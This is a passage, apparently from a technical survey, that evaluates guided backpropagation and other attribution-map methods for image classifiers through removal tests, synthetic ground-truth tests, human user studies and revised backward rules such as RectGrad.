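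Guided backpropagation did badly on photographs. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet. In the first three columns of figures, lower accuracy indicates a better method. In the last column, higher accuracy is better because Hooker and colleagues kept only the top-ranked pixels.

| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
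| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Edge filter | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient map | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% | 71.03% |

When the 90% of pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest were removed, a new network still reached 70.38% accuracy, nearly seven points more than when pixels were removed at random. Hooker and colleagues describe the method as worse than random at every level of removal, but their figures show it doing slightly better than random at the 10% level on all three of their datasets (ImageNet, bird photographs and food photographs).

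The last two columns seem to contradict each other. The top tenth of pixels in guided backpropagation's ranking is more informative than a random tenth, with an accuracy of 71.03% against 63.60%. But the bottom tenth, which remains after the top 90% is removed, is almost as informative as the top tenth.

This is probably because the ranking uses signed values. In the earlier example of a filter sliding over a step in brightness, the map was 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0. Both pixels at the edge stand out, but a signed ranking puts one first and the other last. If we remove the top five pixels, the remaining pixel is on the edge. Guided backpropagation maps of photographs also have positive and negative values side by side along edges, so the pixels at both ends of the ranking probably lie along the object's outline.

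Another result from the same experiments supports this explanation. When Hooker and colleagues squared the map's values before ranking the pixels, which moves large negative values to the top, all three attribution methods in the table became slightly better than random. Guided backpropagation gained 8.43% at the 90% level. The "worse than random" result therefore applies to the signed ranking. A user who looks at the size of the values would get a somewhat better ranking, though still a poor one for a method meant to show what mattered.

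ROAR also has a flaw, which shows in the guided backpropagation results on the bird photographs. Accuracy was 55.47% with half of the pixels removed and 59.76% with 90% removed. Deleting more of a photograph can't add information about the bird, so the extra accuracy presumably came from the pattern of deletions. Because the map is computed from the full photograph, the positions of the remaining pixels can reveal the outline that the deletions should have hidden. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem, calls it information leakage and credits earlier work for identifying it.

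ROAR also gives only indirect evidence about the network that the map explains. If the original network relied on pixel 1 and pixel 2 carries the same information, a new network trained without pixel 1 can learn to use pixel 2 instead. Its accuracy then stays high even though the map correctly marked pixel 1 as important to the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the redundancy and the change of network, but argue that the comparison with random removal still makes the results meaningful and that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundant features.

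How scattered the map is also seems to matter, because a network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing region. Hooker and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps for 15 noisy copies of each image, squared them and averaged the results. Removing the top 90% of pixels by this ranking cut ImageNet accuracy to 15.53%. The pixels removed using the averaged maps tended to cover whole objects, whereas those removed using single maps were spread over the image.

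Experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy after retraining did not drop until 70% of guided backpropagation's top pixels were removed. Integrated Gradients did equally badly, while Grad-CAM, which makes smooth, coarse heatmaps, did much better. The researchers suspected that smoothness helped, so they smoothed their own method's maps, and its score rose to about Grad-CAM's level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a large advantage for Grad-CAM over guided backpropagation on CIFAR-10. Part of that advantage may come from the shape of the heatmaps rather than from identifying more accurately which pixels the network uses.

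### Checking the removal tests

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues proposed an alternative to ROAR that needs less compute. They fine-tune the network once, on images with randomly chosen pixels missing, so that it learns to handle missing pixels. They then remove a random selection of the top-ranked pixels, never more than the share missing during fine-tuning. They test every attribution method on this same network, so the gaps in the fine-tuning images can't leak information from any of the maps.

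*F-Fidelity* tested faithfulness scores on maps whose correct ranking was known. It replaced growing shares of a map with random noise, on the assumption that more noise makes a map worse, so a good score should rank the cleanest version first and the noisiest last. On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the versions of a Grad-CAM heatmap in almost exactly the reverse order, with a correlation of 0.99 where −1 would have been correct. An ordinary removal score without retraining also failed, with a correlation of 0.81. The paper's own score reached −0.60, which is much better but not perfect. For maps made by SmoothGrad with squared values, ROAR reached −0.66 and *F-Fidelity* −1.

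These checks did not include guided backpropagation, and they ranked noisy copies of one map rather than different methods. Still, a benchmark that can score a noisy copy above the original map is not reliable enough to show whether guided backpropagation is worse than random.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) found that the replacement value can determine the outcome of a deletion test. It tested seven attribution methods, but not guided backpropagation, on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. A vision transformer processes an image as patches and uses weights called attention to set how much each patch draws on the others.

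When Poolpol and colleagues replaced patches with a black value far outside the normal range of the scans, the area under the deletion curve was 0.355 for random removal and between 0.346 and 0.358 for the attribution methods, so none of the methods was clearly better than chance by this measure. They then removed patches by blocking the attention to them, which takes the patches out of the computation without replacing any pixels. Random removal now gave 0.512 and Grad-CAM gave 0.336, a large difference. The black patches had probably disrupted the network's output so much that their location hardly mattered.

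The study also reports that the ranking of the two best methods depended on the replacement. That finding is weaker because the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped under every replacement and the test set had only 116 scans.

Fel examined a different weakness, using a score called μ-Fidelity. It removes many random sets of pixels and correlates two numbers for each set u, the sum of the map's values in the set and the fall in the network's output:

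μ-Fidelity = corr( Σᵢ∈ᵤ mapᵢ , f(x) − f(x with u replaced) )

Fel damaged ResNet-50 networks by adding noise to up to 30% of their layers, or by training them with up to 30% wrong labels. The score hardly changed for any of the seven attribution methods, which again did not include guided backpropagation. This result first appeared in *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020).

Fel interprets the score's stability under such damage as correct behavior, because μ-Fidelity measures whether a map matches what the network does, and a map can also match what a damaged network does. On this reading, a high value doesn't show that the network has learned anything sensible. But the stability doesn't prove that the score measures faithfulness, since a score that rewarded maps for marking conspicuous regions might be just as stable.

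### Agreement with occlusion

*Grad-CAM* compares attribution maps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the class score changes. The paper treats occlusion as a reference with high local faithfulness because it measures each patch's effect directly. The rank correlation with occlusion was 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarse class heatmap.

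Both correlations are low. The heatmap mainly suppresses regions that don't support the class, so the improvement suggests that guided backpropagation's correlation is lower partly because it highlights objects unrelated to the class. In the paper's example, the guided backpropagation maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" are indistinguishable, and both show the dog and the cat.

However, occlusion results are not ground truth. The covered images are as unlike the training data as those in a deletion test, and covering one patch has no effect if another patch carries the same information. Occlusion also measures the effect of large changes to whole patches, while the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, so the two can disagree somewhat without either being wrong.

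### How a copy of the edges could pass

When Binder and colleagues blurred the top-ranked patches of each photograph, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient map, even though guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the class. The two-pixel network shows how this is possible.

For the input (2, 1), the logits were 1 for class A and −3 for class B, and the guided backpropagation map was (1, 0) for both. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the logits to −1 and −5, while setting the second to zero raises them to 4 and −2. The first pixel ranks highest in the map, so the map gets the best possible result in a deletion test on either logit. But deleting that pixel lowers both logits by 2, so A still leads B by 4 and the pixel contributes nothing to the choice between them.

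Strong edges in a photograph could act like that first pixel. A network needs outlines and textures to recognize almost any animal, so blurring or covering the main edges will lower the scores of many animal classes at once. A map that copies the edges marks these places without any information about the class, while a random ranking deletes many pixels from areas such as empty sky, where deletion has little effect.

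Poolpol and colleagues provide some evidence that maps without class information can do well. They averaged the maps for all three diagnoses, which removes most of what is specific to one class. Averaging did not worsen the deletion area (lower is better) for Grad-SAM, which was 0.403 for the averaged maps, 0.412 for the ordinary maps and 0.512 for random removal. But it worsened Grad-CAM's from 0.336 to 0.475, so class information can make a large difference for a method that has it. These results are for a transformer on medical scans, and they show only that guided backpropagation could also do well without class information.

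A better test would delete pixels from images that contain objects of two classes and track the gap between the two classes' logits instead of one score. Deleting pixels according to a map that copies edges would remove both objects at about the same rate, while using a map that explains one class should mainly remove the object that supports that class.

### A pixel without a signal

Removal tests lack a correct map to compare with. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, therefore studied a model so simple that they knew where the information was. Its input has two pixels:

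x = s(1, 0) + d(1, 1) = (s + d, d)

Here s is the label the model should recover, and d is a distractor, which affects both pixels but is unrelated to the label. A linear model with weights (1, −1) recovers the label exactly, since (s + d) − d = s. For example, if s = 1 and d = 5, the input is (6, 5) and the output is 1.

The model has no ReLU, so the gradient map, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all return the weights, (1, −1). This map marks the second pixel as strongly as the first, even though the second contains only the distractor. A doctor who used such a map to locate disease in a scan would look in the wrong place.

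The distractor also determines the map's direction. If it enters the pixels as d(1, 2) instead, the right weights are (1, −1/2), and the second pixel's value in the map is halved, although the signal is still in the first pixel alone. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the weights alone can't reveal the signal, because they mostly reflect what the model has to cancel. Finding the signal requires measuring how each pixel varies with the output in the data. In this example, the second pixel doesn't vary with the output if s and d are independent.

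But the model does use the second pixel. Setting it to zero in the example raises the output from 1 to 6. The map (1, −1) describes the function correctly and is wrong only as a picture of where the data carry the label. If faithfulness means showing what the network used, this map is faithful. Kindermans and colleagues make a similar distinction between methods that describe a function and methods that show a signal. They put guided backpropagation among the methods meant to show the signal, which fits its original purpose of showing the pattern that excites a unit, so the criticism still applies when it is used for that purpose.

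The defence also works better for the gradient than for guided backpropagation. Suppose we build the same function from two hidden units with ReLUs:

s = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both networks give the same output for every input, and the gradient map is still (1, −1) wherever the gradient exists. If s = −1 and d = 5, the input is (4, 5) and only the second unit is active. Its output weight is −1, so the backward ReLU removes the signal and the guided backpropagation map is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation therefore gives different maps for two networks that compute the same function, and one of the maps is zero at both pixels even though both affect the output.

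Kindermans and colleagues tested whether distractors are a serious problem in real networks by examining each layer of a VGG-16. They assumed that a unit's signal lies along its weights, which they say is implicit in guided backpropagation, and subtracted this estimated signal from the unit's input. If the estimate were right, nothing in the remainder would predict the unit's output. The subtraction removed some of the predictive information in the first layer, but in higher layers it removed little more than subtracting along a random direction. Subtracting along directions estimated from the data removed much more.

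These measurements concern single units, and a guided backpropagation map combines thousands of them. They are also only weakly related to the results of removal tests. Kindermans and colleagues made maps from each type of signal estimate and deleted 9-by-9-pixel patches from 50,000 ImageNet photographs in the order the maps gave. The linear estimate from data, which solves the two-pixel example perfectly, did worse than the estimate from weights. A more elaborate estimate that treats active and inactive units separately did best by a wide margin. Locating the signal in the data is evidently a different task from finding the pixels that move the output.

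### Pixels that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, planted a different kind of known answer. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and changed the network to process each photograph separately, with its own set of logits. A logit for the top-left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three, and any nonzero value that its map gives to them is wrong. They call this test DiFull, because the inputs are fully disconnected.

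They scored each map by the share of its positive values that fell in the correct photograph:

score = positive values in the correct cell / positive values in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and one that spreads its values evenly scores 0.25. The photographs at the top left and bottom right belonged to the same class, so that the test would catch methods that highlight anything typical of that class. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method, using a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18.

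Guided backpropagation scored nearly perfectly, as did the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. Grad-CAM did worse when applied to the last convolutional layer, because it averages gradients over the whole grid and so highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) also reports near-perfect scores for guided backpropagation on two larger networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

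This success is almost guaranteed, because backpropagation sends signals only along the network's connections, and the backward ReLU can delete signals but not create them. DiFull therefore rules out one gross error, attribution to a disconnected photograph, but it would also give a perfect score to a method that copied the connected one. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge whether the values inside the correct photograph are right.

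In a related test, the Grid Pointing Game, the network takes the whole grid as input and produces one logit per class. All four photographs can now affect the chosen class's logit, and the map should highlight the one that shows that class. At the level of input pixels, guided backpropagation and the other backpropagation methods did poorly, with positive values nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it.

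Guided backpropagation's failure fits the earlier evidence that it hardly responds to the class. But the gradient map also failed, so the backward ReLU can't be the only cause. Some apparent errors may be correct. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the logit of the other, and a faithful map should then highlight both.

The 2023 experiments added layer-wise relevance propagation, with one rule for the fully connected layers and another for most of the convolutional layers. This method did well on the Grid Pointing Game even at the input. But Sixt and colleagues had found that, with a similar mixture of rules, the fully connected layers mostly affect the brightness of broad regions. A method can get a high score on this test by brightening the correct quarter of the grid, without showing which details of the photograph support the class.

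## Studies with human viewers

A removal test or a planted answer can show whether a map is right, but not whether a person can use it. Researchers often call guided backpropagation maps easy for humans to understand. This could mean that a viewer can recognize what the map shows, use it to predict the network's output, or use it to judge whether the network deserves trust. None of these abilities guarantees the others. For example, someone can recognize a dog in a map without being able to predict the network's output for the next photograph.

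### Naming the class

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies for *Grad-CAM* on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In one, they chose PASCAL VOC photographs that contained objects from exactly two categories. They made maps for these categories with VGG-16 and AlexNet, and asked 43 workers which category each map depicted. For each of four methods, they collected nine answers for each of 90 image-category pairs.

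Workers picked the right category 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, 53.33% with DeconvNet and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarse class heatmap. A short version of *Grad-CAM* explains that the workers chose between the two categories in the photograph, so guessing would give about 50%.

Guided backpropagation therefore did no better than chance, though it probably wasn't reliably worse either. If all 810 answers were independent, 44.44% would be clearly below chance. But people who see the same map tend to pick the same object, so the answers may provide only about as much evidence as 90 independent ones. With 90 answers, a gap of five or six points from 50% is quite ordinary. The 17-point gap between guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM is harder to attribute to chance, since both methods explained the same 90 pairs.

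This fits the earlier evidence that guided maps hardly change with the class. The workers could presumably see both objects but not tell which one the map was supposed to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues also remark that guided backpropagation maps look nicer than DeconvNet's, even though workers did better with DeconvNet.

### Faces that the network could not read

In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) tested recognition by asking 62 people whether partly shown faces looked angry or happy. Each face first appeared with only the 5% of pixels that an attribution map ranked highest, and the share then rose in steps to 60%. People could also answer that they didn't know.

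One experiment compared guided backpropagation with the gradient map and layer-wise relevance propagation. When people saw between 6% and 15% of the pixels, they were almost twice as certain with guided backpropagation as with the gradient map, judging by how often they answered "I don't know".

This is good evidence that the maps are readable, but the network was bad at the task. Going by its published scores, it classified about 59% of the 114 faces correctly, while always answering "happiness" would have reached 61%. People who recognized a smile in the pixels that guided backpropagation selected saw something the network mostly failed to use. The copying mechanism would explain this, because mouths and eyes have strong edges, and a map that keeps strong edges keeps a face readable even if the network classifies it wrongly.

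Biessmann and Refiano also measured how well the network classified the masked faces. These automatic scores did not rank the methods consistently, and they were poor predictors of which method helped people.

### Predicting the network's output

The main studies of whether people can predict a network's output used attribution methods other than guided backpropagation. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people predicted how a network would classify images. They were right 60.7% of the time with saliency maps and 55.1% without, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

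Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the network's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could reveal the answer without explaining anything. If the maps were visible, a method that drew a circle for one class and a square for the other would let participants predict perfectly.

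The experiment scores a method by its utility:

utility = accuracy of people who trained with maps / accuracy of people who trained without them

A value above 1 means the maps helped. Different people took part in each condition, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another method. One group trained with control maps that marked conspicuous regions without using the network.

In the first of three tasks, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and people had to discover this. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by overall shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused, and half of the examples were its mistakes. The table gives the utility over all three sessions, with an asterisk where it differed significantly from training without maps.

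| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with the huskies. In the last session, people who had trained with it predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had trained without maps. No method helped with the foxes.

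Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness, measured with a deletion test, did not explain the differences in usefulness. If anything, the methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful. A better predictor was how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked to a person. A map can mark a fox's ears, but if both species' ears look much the same, the viewer still doesn't know what about the ears decided the answer. This explanation is plausible but comes from only three tasks. Fel reached the same general conclusion in 2024, that attribution maps are good enough to find biases in simple cases but do not help in complex ones.

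The study did not include guided backpropagation. The failure on the foxes would probably occur with this method too, because its maps also show where something is but not which property mattered. Their finer detail might help a little, but they show details that counted against the class as well as those that counted for it.

The success with the huskies is much less certain to carry over. A useful map there has to mark the snow and leave out the animal, but guided backpropagation tends to outline whatever has strong edges. The control maps, which mark conspicuous regions, did not help at all. However, Yona and Greenfeld found that guided maps left out a photograph that the network had learned to ignore, so the guided map for a network that relies only on snow might show little of the dog. The ranking of the methods also changed from task to task, so any guess at the score of an untested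 method would be unreliable.

### Trusting a network

In their other study, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 workers which of two networks, VGG-16 or AlexNet, was more reliable. VGG-16 is more accurate on these photographs, with a mean average precision (a standard accuracy score) of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. The researchers used only images on which both networks gave the correct answer, so the workers had to judge by the maps. Ratings ran from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was +1.00 ("slightly more reliable") with guided backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

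The workers picked the better network, but the study compared only one pair, and those two networks would give different-looking maps even without training. The first-layer filters that make up a guided map are 11 pixels wide in AlexNet and 3 in VGG-16, so VGG-16 should give a finer picture, and the workers may have preferred that. Comparing a well-trained VGG-16 with a badly trained one would have been a fairer test.

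Other studies measure trust in ways that are even less related to whether the network is reliable. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which revises Grad-CAM, showed 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning two maps for each of 250 images and asked which best described the object. The new method scored 109.69 against 56.08 for Grad-CAM, and the paper treats this as evidence of greater trust in the network. But participants judged only how well the maps described the object, and both maps explained the same VGG-16, so their preferences could not show whether the network was reliable.

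Researchers still use ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision viewed gradient maps from three differently trained networks. They rated how much they agreed that each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. Neither statement has a correct answer, so the ratings cannot be checked against one.

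In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people an image, a ResNet-34's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. Some people also saw a heatmap from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small part of the image that keeps the class score highest. Others saw three similar training images of the predicted class. Another group saw the output of a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the ResNet-34.

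The study deliberately mixed images the network classified correctly, images it misclassified and attacked images. On general ImageNet photographs, people were right 72.44% of the time without a visual explanation, 72.58% with Grad-CAM, 73.85% with Extremal Perturbation and 76.08% with the similar images. On photographs of dogs, where the network had to name the breed, Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy from 61.71% to 56.67%. Most participants couldn't tell the breeds apart themselves, so a heatmap over a dog's body gave them little they could check.

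Heatmaps look better when the results exclude attacked images and are weighted by how often easy and hard images occur in ImageNet. The network alone, with the best confidence threshold, then reached 80.79%, people without a visual explanation 84.79%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.77%. But the program that ignored the network gave a roughly similar improvement. Nguyen and colleagues found that its users rejected answers more often, which happened to help when the network was wrong. Better decisions with a heatmap therefore don't prove that the heatmap contains information about the network.

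That matters for guided backpropagation, which the study did not test. In a photograph with one object, its maps somewhat resemble the program's, since they show the object whichever class the user asks about. They might improve people's decisions for the same reason. The researchers had dropped the gradient map and Integrated Gradients after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. They would probably have kept guided backpropagation, but only because its maps are clean.

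Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three common automatic scores, which compare a heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the object, predict people's accuracy. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the correlations for the other combinations of method and dataset ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. These scores measure whether a map highlights the object, so a better measure of faithfulness could still predict accuracy more closely. However, the deletion scores in the study by Colin and colleagues did not.

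The wider literature is just as mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared maps with no maps. Of these, 55.3% found at least one benefit, 70.2% found at least one case of no effect, and 29.8% found at least one harm; a study could count in all three groups. The task mattered more than the attribution method. Maps were most consistently useful for finding biases and bugs, but they rarely helped people classify images. More than half of the 68 studies used Grad-CAM, so the review provides little evidence about guided backpropagation in particular.

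Müller also describes a recurring harm in which people accept wrong answers because a map makes them look reasonable. Müller cites Biessmann and Refiano's experiment as part of the evidence and adds that this happens particularly when maps are easy to use. If so, the clarity of guided backpropagation's maps could be a drawback when the network is wrong.

### Agreement with medical knowledge

People accept such maps because they look plausible, which risks the confirmation bias that Adebayo and colleagues warned about. They may also wrongly reject a strange-looking map that accurately reflects a strange network. *AttributionLab* (2023) nevertheless describes human judgement of maps as useful for debugging.

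*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested whether people can tell from attribution maps what a network relied on. The researchers trained networks on photographs with captions written into the image, some of them wrong. They then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. Their ratings identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

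Experts have the same problem, and it is harder for them because they have stronger expectations. In November 2025, for example, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues published *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*. People with this syndrome have an extra electrical pathway between the upper and lower chambers of the heart, which doctors need to locate before they can destroy it. The researchers trained a network to place the pathway in one of 24 regions, using 8,842 simulated electrocardiograms, all from a computer model of one healthy person's heart with pathways added. The network they chose to explain was right 95.03% of the time.

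The researchers computed maps with guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, only for signals the network classified correctly. The expert who had generated the data then compared the maps by eye with the simulated spread of electrical activity through the heart. The maps highlighted the QRS complex, the large spike that appears as the lower chambers activate, and the delta wave, a slurred start to that spike typical of the syndrome. Guided backpropagation highlighted particular leads (the 12 views of the heart that an electrocardiogram records), while Grad-CAM marked broad stretches across many of them.

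The researchers also added up the absolute Guided Grad-CAM values for each lead. V2 had the highest total, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL. An earlier study of the same simulated data had found that V2 was the most sensitive to the pathway's position. Ragonesi and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the network learned real physiology instead of accidental patterns.

The agreement makes the maps plausible, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. The researchers had cut each signal down to the 200 milliseconds around the QRS complex before training, so almost any map would have highlighted the complex. Guided backpropagation also tends to highlight abrupt changes, and the QRS complex is the most abrupt part of an electrocardiogram. An untrained network might have produced a similar map, but the researchers did not test this.

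The ranking of the leads is more informative, since V2 was not guaranteed to come first. But the earlier study measured which lead carries information about the pathway, and a network doesn't have to use the most informative lead when several others are sufficient. Replacing V2 with an uninformative signal and measuring the loss of accuracy would test more directly whether the network relies on it. The researchers warn that V2's prominence may reflect the position of one person's heart, and that no formal method exists for validating what the maps seem to show.

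### Forecasting the map itself

None of these studies asked people to predict how the attribution method would behave, for example whether the map would change for another class. The closest tasks were about the network. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), people predicted which of two sets of image patches the network would score higher. Müller lists three studies in which people predicted which areas of an image the network relied on. When a method is unfaithful, predicting what the network relied on is different from predicting what the map will show. For example, someone could correctly expect a guided map to outline both the cat and the dog and still not know which animal the network used.

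No task in Müller's list involves predicting the attribution map. However, the review left out studies of users' mental models, so such an experiment may still exist.

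## Revised backward rules

Guided backpropagation's main fault is that its maps hardly change with the class, largely because the backward ReLU discards every negative signal. Researchers have revised the rule in many ways, though some aimed more to reduce noise than to make the maps depend on the class. Revisions that still pass only positive signals have the same fault. Those that also pass negative signals produce maps that change more with the class but tend to be noisier. Other revisions add a coarse class heatmap, or something close to one, which improves which region the map highlights more than the detail within it.

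### Raising the threshold

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, wanted to remove the noise from gradient maps. They suspected that networks don't filter out irrelevant features on the forward pass. An irrelevant feature can still activate a unit, and the gradient then flows back through that unit to pixels that hardly matter. Their method, RectGrad, blocks the signal at unimportant units. It multiplies a unit's activation a by the signal R that reaches it from above, and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold τ:

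T = R if a · R > τ, otherwise 0

At the pixels, RectGrad multiplies the result by the input and sets negative values to zero.

In the two-pixel network with input (2, 1), the hidden units have activations of 2, 1 and 0 and receive the signals 1, −1 and 1 for class A. Multiplying each activation by its signal gives 2, −1 and 0. With a threshold of zero, only the first unit passes its signal on, which gives the guided backpropagation map, (1, 0). A zero threshold reproduces guided backpropagation in any ReLU network, because activations are never negative, so the product is positive only if the unit is active and the signal is positive. The final multiplication by the input turns (1, 0) into (2, 0).

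Kim and colleagues set the threshold separately for each layer, usually so that only the top 2% of products passed. On photographs of butterflies, the maps barely changed as the threshold rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile. Most activations are zero, so the threshold stayed near zero and the maps resembled guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. Above the 95th percentile, the maps showed mainly the spots on the wings.

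Kim and colleagues pasted the same patch of random noise into the corner of every CIFAR-10 training image, so the patch carried no information about the label. The trained network's gradient map still had non-zero values there, while RectGrad gave the patch very little attribution. They took this as evidence that gradient maps can be inaccurate. But a network can respond to an uninformative patch, and if changing the patch would change the logits, the gradient map correctly has non-zero values there. The distractor pixel that Kindermans and colleagues studied has the same ambiguity.

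RectGrad also had the best scores when Kim and colleagues removed pixels and retrained the network. The area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.5385 for RectGrad, 0.5504 for guided backpropagation and 0.5562 for random removal, so the gain was small. The gain was larger when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead, with an area above the curve (lower is better) of 0.3382 for RectGrad and 0.4270 for guided backpropagation. Both tests share ROAR's weakness that the pattern of missing pixels can itself reveal the object.

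Kim and colleagues also believed that RectGrad had solved the class problem. They argued that Nie and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it, because the product of activation and signal doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold varies between layers. After adversarial attacks, RectGrad's maps changed a great deal on some images and hardly at all on others.

Later tests contradicted this. Sixt and colleagues found that RectGrad, at its recommended threshold, made unrelated backward signals almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Khakzar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between RectGrad's maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes, the same as for guided backpropagation. RectGrad also failed the weight randomization test.

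The example with eight arrows suggests why a higher threshold doesn't help. The threshold keeps the most active units, whose weights most resemble the image. The active units at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees have activations of about 0.38, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves one unit per class, at 0 degrees for class A and 45 degrees for class B. Before the final multiplication, each map has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the image and 0.71 to the other map, the same figures as for guided backpropagation.

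### Positive gradients along a path

In *Improving Explainability of Integrated Gradients with Guided Non-Linearity* (2020), Kwon, Koo and Cho applied the backward ReLU to Integrated Gradients. They set negative gradients to zero at every ReLU and max-pooling unit before adding up the gradients along the path from a baseline image to the input image. They justify this by analogy with nerve cells, where some inputs make a cell more likely to fire and others less likely. They argue that to find the cause of a prediction, one should follow only the inputs that promote firing.

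The main evidence comes from deletion and insertion scores on 5,000 ImageNet images and five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The new rule beat Integrated Gradients on both measures and had the best deletion score of all methods tested. For a photograph of a stone wall, the deletion score fell from 0.338 to 0.125 (lower is better) and the insertion score rose from 0.597 to 0.918 (higher is better).

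But the rule loses one of the main attractions of Integrated Gradients, that the values in a map add up to the difference in the logit between the photograph and the baseline. In the two-pixel network, take (0, 0) as the baseline. The same two hidden units are active along the path from there to (2, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives (2, −1) for class A and (2, −5) for class B. These add up to 1 and −3, the two logits. With guided non-linearity, the map is (2, 0) for both classes, and its total of 2 matches neither logit.

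The better deletion scores don't show that the new rule fixes the class problem, because a map that only copies the image's strong edges can also score well. In the example, the new rule removes the only part of the map that differed between the classes.

### Letting negative signals through

Khakzar and colleagues tested whether passing only positive signals makes the maps for different classes nearly the same. They changed RectGrad to compare the threshold with the absolute value of the product, so that strong negative signals could pass too. The correlation between the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes fell from 0.99 to 0.72. In layer-wise relevance propagation, removing the preference for positive contributions lowered the correlation from 0.99 to 0.59.

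They also used the pointing game, which checks whether the highest value in a map falls on an object of the chosen class. A method can score well by always pointing to the most conspicuous object, so they added a restricted version. For each photograph with several classes of object, they computed only the map for the highest-scoring class and used it for all the others. If accuracy hardly drops, the separate class maps were pointing to the same place. Accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.5% for guided backpropagation and from 51.2% to 50.0% for RectGrad. It fell further for the two-sided RectGrad, from 59.5% to 53.8%, so that method's maps depended more on the class. The two-sided RectGrad was also more accurate than the other two in the original game.

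This is good evidence against positive-only rules, because each comparison changes only how the rule treats negative signals. It is weaker evidence for the two-sided versions, because a correlation of 0.72 is still high, and Khakzar and colleagues warn that methods whose maps change with the class may not be class-sensitive.

Kim and colleagues had already tried a very similar two-sided rule and rejected it. In their example, the output is a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ and the activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. A threshold on absolute value would select the third unit, although it counts most strongly against the class, whereas RectGrad selects the second.

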